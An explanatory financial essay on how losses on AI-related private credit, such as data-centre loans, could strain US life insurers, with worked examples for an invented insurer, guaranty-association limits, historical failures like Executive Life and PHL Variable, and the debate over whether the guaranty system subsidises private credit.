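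It also leaves out two things that would hurt the insurer, and they probably matter more in a severe slump. Other investments may lose value at the same time, and rating agencies may downgrade the AI debt that hasn't defaulted, which would raise the insurer's capital charges.

### When regulators have to act

US regulators make a few adjustments to an insurer's surplus and compare the result with its risk-based capital. State laws set four levels at which action is required or allowed. In the table, the invented insurer holds four times the basic requirement, as in the earlier examples, so the requirement is $17.5 million.

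| Level | Surplus falls below | For the invented insurer | Consequence |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Company action | 100% of the requirement | $17.5 million | The insurer must give regulators a plan to restore its capital |
| Regulatory action | 75% | $13.1 million | The regulator must examine the insurer and order changes |
| Authorised control | 50% | $8.8 million | The regulator may take over the insurer |
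| Mandatory control | 35% | $6.1 million | The regulator must take it over, apart from a short grace period |

Life insurers can reach the company action level somewhat earlier if their capital is falling quickly.

At a 50% loss rate, the insurer with AI debt at 105% of surplus would lose $36.8 million, more than half its surplus, and have about $33.3 million left. If rating agencies also cut the surviving half of the debt from BBB to B, the insurer's capital requirement would rise to roughly $19.9 million. It would still have 167% of that requirement, so the regulator would have no formal reason to step in.

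If the insurer's other assets also lost 2% of their value, it would lose another $18.5 million. Surplus would drop to $14.7 million, or 74% of the requirement, and the regulator would have to examine the company. A bad recession would be enough to cause a 2% loss on ordinary bonds and mortgages. For an insurer this exposed, AI debt is most dangerous when losses on it are followed by losses on other assets.

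Regulators are supposed to take control of an insurer while it still has some surplus, so that policyholders can be paid in full. This works if the accounts are accurate. At the mandatory control level, the hypothetical insurer would report a surplus of $6.1 million. If its $250 million of private loans were worth 3% less than reported, its liabilities would actually exceed its assets by $1.4 million.

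A regulator that takes over an insurer normally asks a state court to put it into rehabilitation. The regulator can then stop withdrawals, sell investments and move policies to another insurer. With the court's approval, it can also lower policyholders' interest or cut their benefits. Courts generally insist that policyholders get at least what they would have got in a liquidation, where the receiver closes the company and pays out what remains. But policyholders can wait years to find out how much that is.

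### How much the industry can absorb

US life insurers had a record capital and surplus of about $536 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *US Insurance Outlook ’26* (Esterov and Chen, 2026). A 20% loss on the $807 billion of highly illiquid debt that Moody's counted would cost $161 billion, or 30% of that surplus. A 20% loss on S&P's broader total of $1.9 trillion in privately placed bonds would use up 71%. AI debt is only part of either total, so AI losses alone could not make the whole industry insolvent, but they could bankrupt an individual insurer with a large holding and a small surplus.

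The industry has less room for error than usual. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from May 2026, found leverage at the largest life insurers "well into the upper quartile" of its historical range. According to 樊, leverage was still historically high in the November report. Fed staff divide general account assets by capital, using general accounting rules and leaving out unrealised gains and losses on most bonds. The measure covers the ten largest publicly traded life insurers, so it excludes mutuals and probably Athene, whose ordinary shares no longer trade separately from Apollo's.

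Leverage is the ratio of assets to surplus. The hypothetical insurer's leverage is about 14 to 1, so a 7% fall in its assets would wipe out its surplus. At 20 to 1, a 5% fall would be enough, and at 50 to 1, a 2% fall would be.

Official bodies have mostly reacted calmly. According to NOLHGA (2025), the national organisation of life and health guaranty associations, the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research called insurers' vulnerabilities modest and little changed in November 2025. It also said that life insurers' credit risk had been rising for more than a decade but was still smaller than banks'. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing in the Treasury's work had shown a systemic problem from private credit (NOLHGA, 2026). Both judgements are about the whole financial system, so even if both are right, a medium-sized insurer could fail and freeze its customers'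 savings.

### How an insurer can fail without many defaults

An insurer can run out of money even when nearly all its borrowers pay, because higher interest rates or bad publicity can lead customers to withdraw their savings early. A saver who earns 4% has a reason to leave when new annuities pay 6%, and the same rise in rates lowers the price of the bonds the insurer must sell to pay her.

The table shows what happens if many of the hypothetical insurer's customers leave within a year. The insurer first uses its $50 million of cash, then sells public bonds at 90 cents per dollar of book value. No borrower defaults in the example, which leaves out the year's profit and the accounting rules that can spread some bond losses over several years.

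| $ million | 30% leave, paying a 5% charge | 60% leave, paying a 5% charge | 60% leave, paying no charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promises that customers cash in | 279 | 558 | 558 |
| Cash the insurer pays them | 265 | 530 | 558 |
| Loss on the bonds it sells | 24 | 53 | 56 |
| Surrender charges it keeps | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| Surplus left | 60 | 45 | 14 |
| Private loans and mortgages, as a share of remaining assets | 49% | 84% | 91% |

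The surrender charge covers about half of the insurer's loss on the bonds. Many annuities also have a market value adjustment, which reduces the payout further if interest rates have risen since the customer bought the contract. State law commonly lets an insurer delay paying surrender values for up to six months, but doing so would probably frighten its remaining customers.

AI debt becomes relevant in the last row, because the customers who stay depend on a pool of mostly private loans and mortgages. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the hardest-to-value loans are difficult to sell when policyholders want their money in an emergency or a downturn. ICLE, in *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026), says insurers are well placed to earn the extra yield on such loans because they generally hold assets to maturity. Both arguments are right within limits, but an insurer can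 hold a loan to maturity only if its customers stay.

A run on this scale would be extraordinary. Even after 60% of its customers leave, the hypothetical insurer still has public bonds and hasn't sold any private loans. Pranjal Drall, a doctoral candidate in financial economics at Yale, also doubts that all customers have the same reason to run. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he contrasts an insurer whose customers hold small policies with one whose customers hold policies worth $1 million or more. Guaranty associations cover the small policies in full, so those customers have little to gain by leaving, but much of the value of the larger policies is uncovered.

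This reasoning may be too optimistic about the first group. A saver with a fully covered $100,000 annuity can still lose access to her money for years during a rehabilitation, so she has good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. She may also not know that the association exists, because state laws generally forbid insurers and agents from using guaranty coverage as a selling point.

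Institutional investors are likely to react faster than savers. Insurers borrow from them through funding agreements, contracts that pay a fixed return and often back notes that trade in the bond market. These investors can't usually demand their money early, but they can refuse to lend again when an agreement ends. According to NOLHGA, the Federal Reserve in November 2025 listed notes backed by funding agreements among the instruments that have come under notable stress, mainly in 2007–2009. In its May 2026 overview, the Fed found that these and similar borrowings, which it calls nontraditional liabilities, had grown further but were only a small share of the industry's general account assets. That share varies widely between insurers, and Athene has been one of the biggest sellers of funding agreements.

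NAIC staff reached a similar judgement in their review of risks for 2025. They found that life insurers had significantly increased their operating leverage to improve returns, but that predictable liabilities and careful matching of assets to them reduced the danger.

Funding agreements also affect what savers get after a failure. Suppose the invented insurer fails with $850 million of assets against $930 million of promises, and $100 million of those promises are funding agreements. If the investors rank equally with annuity holders, everyone gets about 91 cents on the dollar. If the investors rank behind them, the $830 million owed to savers can be paid in full. The NAIC's model law on receiverships broadly covers funding agreements, but NAIC regulators have written that the receivership and guaranty laws exist to protect consumers and "not absorb institutional investment losses".

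### What guaranty associations pay

Every state has a guaranty association, and policyholders normally rely on the one in the state where they live. The associations generally step in after a court declares the insurer insolvent and orders its liquidation, not when a rehabilitation begins. They then pay claims, keep the policies in force themselves or pay a healthy insurer to take them over.

The most common limits are:

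- $300,000 for a death benefit under a life policy
- $100,000 for a life policy's cash value
- $250,000 for the present value of an annuity

Several states have higher limits, including New York at $500,000. California covers only 80% of an annuity's value, up to $250,000, so even a small annuity there can be partly uncovered. The limits apply to each customer's contracts with one failed insurer, so someone with $400,000 can stay within a $250,000 limit by splitting the money evenly between annuities from two unrelated companies.

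Anything above the limit becomes a claim on the failed insurer's assets. In the example where those assets cover 91% of what the insurer owes, a saver with a $400,000 annuity gets $250,000 from the association and about $137,000 of the remaining $150,000 from the receiver. She loses about $13,000, or 3%. If the assets covered only 60%, she would lose $60,000. A Californian with a $100,000 annuity would lose about $1,700 in the first case and $8,000 in the second.

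On the Capitol Forum call, the host described a widow with a $1 million life policy and a $300,000 limit as losing $700,000. She would lose that much only if the insurer had nothing left. If she recovered 91 cents on the dollar above the limit, she would eventually lose about $60,000. Life insurers seldom lose most of their assets, so customers with large policies usually face a long wait and a partial loss.

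The associations hold little money in advance. After an insurer fails, each one bills the other life insurers operating in its state in proportion to their premiums. States usually cap these bills at about 2% of an insurer's relevant premiums a year. Americans bought $461 billion of retail annuities in 2025, so if all of that counted, the associations could raise at most about $9 billion a year for annuities. If an insurer with investments as large as Athene's $387 billion failed with a shortfall equal to 10% of them, the associations would need $39 billion, more than four years of bills at that maximum. They could spread payments over decades, because most of what the insurer had promised would not be due at once, but customers might wait much longer than after a small failure.

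Nobody has tested the system with a company of that size. Andrew Granato, a law professor at the University of Texas who used to work on insurance at the Chicago Fed, told Dayen that it was an open question whether running a major failure through some 50 state associations "is even logistically possible". The federal government rescued AIG in 2008 before its life insurers had to go through that process.

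### Who ends up paying the levy

In most states, an insurer can subtract the guaranty levies it has paid from the state tax it owes on premiums, usually over five to ten years, so the state collects less tax. Dayen puts the number at 44 states, while the host of the Capitol Forum call said 40.

If an insurer pays a $100 million levy and takes a $20 million tax credit at the end of each of the next five years, those credits are worth about $87 million today at 5% interest. If the credits are instead $10 million a year for ten years, they are worth about $77 million. The state bears roughly 77% to 87% of the cost and the insurer bears the rest, as long as the insurer owes enough tax to use the credits and the state allows the whole amount.

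The better the guaranty system protects policyholders, the more of the loss it shifts to other insurers and, through them, to state taxpayers. Annuity holders who recover all their money may therefore still bear a small part of the loss as taxpayers.

### If an offshore reinsurer fails

If a Bermudan reinsurer fails, the original insurer still has to pay its customers, now out of its own assets. The guaranty association has no role unless the insurer fails too.

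Suppose the hypothetical insurer has transferred another $300 million of obligations to policyholders, and the same amount of assets, to a reinsurer, which then loses its own capital and 10% of those assets. The insurer takes back the $300 million of obligations with only $270 million of assets to back them, and the missing $30 million comes out of its $70 million of surplus. It also needs capital to support the policies it has taken back. Insurers can reduce this risk by keeping the assets on their own books or requiring the reinsurer to put them in a trust, but neither helps much if the assets have lost value.

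Life insurers have moved nearly $2 trillion of liabilities to offshore and captive reinsurers, according to Berry, and the NAIC now requires tests of whether the assets backing those liabilities would be sufficient in bad markets. These tests should reveal some weaknesses before a failure. But if a reinsurer and the original insurer own pieces of the same AI loans, losses on those loans could force the insurer to take back policies just when its own surplus had fallen.

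### Executive Life and PHL Variable

Executive Life of California is the closest large precedent for an insurer that invested heavily in one risky kind of debt. During the 1980s it put more than half of its roughly $10 billion of assets into junk bonds, many of them from the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert. Drexel went bankrupt in February 1990, junk bond prices fell sharply, and Executive Life's customers withdrew billions of dollars. California's regulator seized the company in April 1991.

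The court froze withdrawals. For a time, people drawing retirement incomes received only 70% of their monthly payments. The regulator sold the junk bonds for about $3.25 billion to investors connected with the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, and a new insurer took over the policies in September 1993, with help from guaranty associations. Junk bonds recovered soon after the sale, and the buyers made large profits. Litigation over the deal, including the bank's hidden role, lasted about two decades and recovered more money for policyholders. But California's state auditor concluded in 2008 that policyholders had suffered significant losses.

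Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and Stuart Gilson argued in 1994 that bad publicity and the resulting run did much to bring down the insurer First Executive. If so, regulators who seize an insurer during a panic can turn a temporary fall in prices into a permanent loss. That is a serious risk for AI debt too, although old chips would not recover their value if a regulator waited.

Executive Life's sister company in New York is a more disturbing case. Many of its customers were accident victims who had accepted annuities as legal settlements. It paid everyone in full for more than 20 years after regulators took it over, although it didn't have enough money to do so indefinitely. When it went into liquidation in 2013, about 1,500 people had their payments reduced, some by more than half. Paying the early claims in full had left less money for later ones.

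PHL Variable failed mainly because of the large life policies it sold to older people in the 2000s. Investors ended up owning many of these policies and seldom let valuable ones lapse, so more death benefits came due than PHL could afford. It had also passed much of the business to captive reinsurers, which made its finances look better without bringing in much outside money.

Connecticut's regulator put PHL into rehabilitation in May 2024. The court blocked most withdrawals and temporarily limited payments to $300,000 on life policies and $250,000 on annuities, close to the usual guaranty limits. Estimates of the shortfall later rose to around $2 billion. At the end of 2025, families with claims above those limits still didn't know how much of the excess they would get.

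Neither case proves that AI debt will cause a similar failure. Junk bonds were a far larger share of Executive Life's assets than AI debt seems to be of Athene's, and PHL had a different problem. The recent failure of Colorado Bankers Life is closer to what people fear from insurers that lend to their owners. Its owner, Greg Lindberg, steered customers' money into loans to his own companies. North Carolina's regulator took over the insurer in 2019 and restricted withdrawals. The guaranty associations began covering customers only when the liquidation took effect at the end of November 2024, so even savers who were fully within the coverage limits waited more than five years.

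### The argument that taxpayers are subsidising private credit

Dayen's August article in *The American Prospect* relied on a law paper published in July, *Private Credit's State Backstop* (Granato and Drall, 2026). The paper argues that private equity firms profit from the life insurers they own while passing the risk to competitors and taxpayers.

They say the owner earns the gap between what investments yield and what customers receive, plus fees for managing those investments. They identify three ways the guaranty system subsidises this business. Regulators can't easily value private credit, so an insurer may look better capitalised than it is. Policyholders have little reason to watch what their insurer buys, so the owner can charge high fees. And associations bill surviving insurers by premium volume instead of risk, so cautious insurers help pay for the failures of reckless ones.

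The paper is about private credit in general, and this argument does not depend on AI debt going bad. Dayen connected it to AI by pointing to private credit firms' loans to data centres. Drall supported the connection in an interview with Dayen, saying that the more the financial system concentrates on such lending, the more "AI better work out".

The researchers have some evidence that insurers change under private equity ownership. According to Dayen, they found that the new owner typically halves an insurer's investment staff, and eliminates the team in a third of cases. In 2024, insurers owned by private equity put 49.5% of their new investments into privately placed securities, compared with about 14% at other insurers. S&P found that private placements make up 48.4% of all life insurers' bonds. It must be using a broader definition, since the industry could hardly have reached that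 share if insurers without private equity owners put only about 14% of their new investments into such securities.

Their evidence that owners sell assets to their insurers at inflated prices is more mixed. On the Capitol Forum call, they described a Blue Owl fund selling loans at about 99 cents on the dollar to Kuvare, an insurer with close ties to Blue Owl. Shares in a listed Blue Owl fund with almost the same loans were trading at a 20% discount. The discount followed worries about software companies, not data centres.

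That discount probably overstates how much the loans had fallen. A fund with $100 million of investors' money and $100 million of borrowing owns $200 million of loans. If its shares trade 20% below their stated value, investors are valuing the loans at about $180 million, or 90 cents on the dollar, and fees can explain some of the gap. The insurer may still have paid too much, but by less than the 19 cents the comparison suggests. The researchers also cite a study that compared purchases of the same asset on the same day and found that insurers paid 0.1% to 0.4% more when the seller was an affiliate, or $1 million to $4 million on $1 billion of loans. This finding supports the claim of a conflict of interest much better than the claim that insurers are dumping grounds.

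An owner would also lose its own investment if the insurer failed. If Apollo or another manager charged the hypothetical insurer 0.2% a year on $1,000 million, its fees would take 35 years to equal the $70 million of surplus, or seven years at 1%. An owner has a strong reason to risk failure only if it charges high fees or put in little of the capital itself. Drall suspects that small firms with less to lose are the greater danger. That seems right, though he called it a hunch and the host of the call disagreed.

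Dayen also attributed to the paper the claim that private credit default rates above 15% could make insurers insolvent. On the Capitol Forum call the same month, Drall credited a similar figure to unfinished research by Michael Ohlrogge of New York University, and spoke of impairments of 15% or 20%. A default rate is different from an impairment. If 15% of loans default and lenders recover 60% of the money owed on them, they lose only 6% of the total lent.

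In his own rough calculation, Drall assumed that private credit is 15% of an insurer's assets, so a 20% impairment would cost 3% of the total. He thought a loss of 3% or 4% of assets might be enough to wipe out an insurer's capital. That is true of an insurer with leverage of 25 or 30 to 1, but the invented insurer would lose 43% of its surplus and survive. Drall stressed that the outcome depends on how far other assets fall at the same time, and said insurers would be fine under low or moderate stress.

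### The industry's reply

KBRA published the most direct answer, *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency*, on 6 August 2026. It calls guaranty funds a last resort and says the bailout argument depends on a long chain of inferences. KBRA argues that an insurer can own private credit without being close to insolvency, and that anyone who describes the funds as a backstop for private credit should first show that insurers are likely to fail with large shortfalls. This demand is fair, because Granato and Drall explain convincingly who would pay after a failure but have much less evidence about how likely one is.

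KBRA is less persuasive when it describes guaranty funds as paid for by the industry and not "through taxpayer appropriations". No legislature votes to spend the money, but a state that gives back most of a levy through tax credits has still paid for most of it. Dayen overstates the funds' role when he writes that they pay all of a failed insurer's liabilities. The insurer's own assets pay most of them, and the funds' coverage is limited.

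Insurers had defended private credit before the paper appeared, so they could not address its guaranty argument. In April, replying to a *Financial Times* article about private credit, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI, 2026) said that life insurers' investments did not pose a fundamental risk to policyholders or the financial system. In a reply to another *Financial Times* article on the subject that month, ACLI cited an S&P report that found companies were responsibly managing the difficulty of selling these assets.

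ICLE argues that losses on private credit generally fall on investors who knowingly accepted the risk, not on depositors or the public safety net. That fits a pension fund that invests in a credit fund, but not an annuity holder, who accepted a guaranteed 4% and probably doesn't know that her insurer lent the money to a data centre.

Granato and Drall suggest two ways to make owners pay more of the cost. Insurers would pay a charge in advance for holding assets that are hard to value, and the receiver of a failed insurer could claim part of the guaranty levy from the insurer's parent company. An owner who expected that claim would have a stronger reason to keep the insurer well capitalised. The charge on hard-to-value assets would be cruder, because an insurer would pay it on a sound private loan backed by Meta as well as on a bad one.
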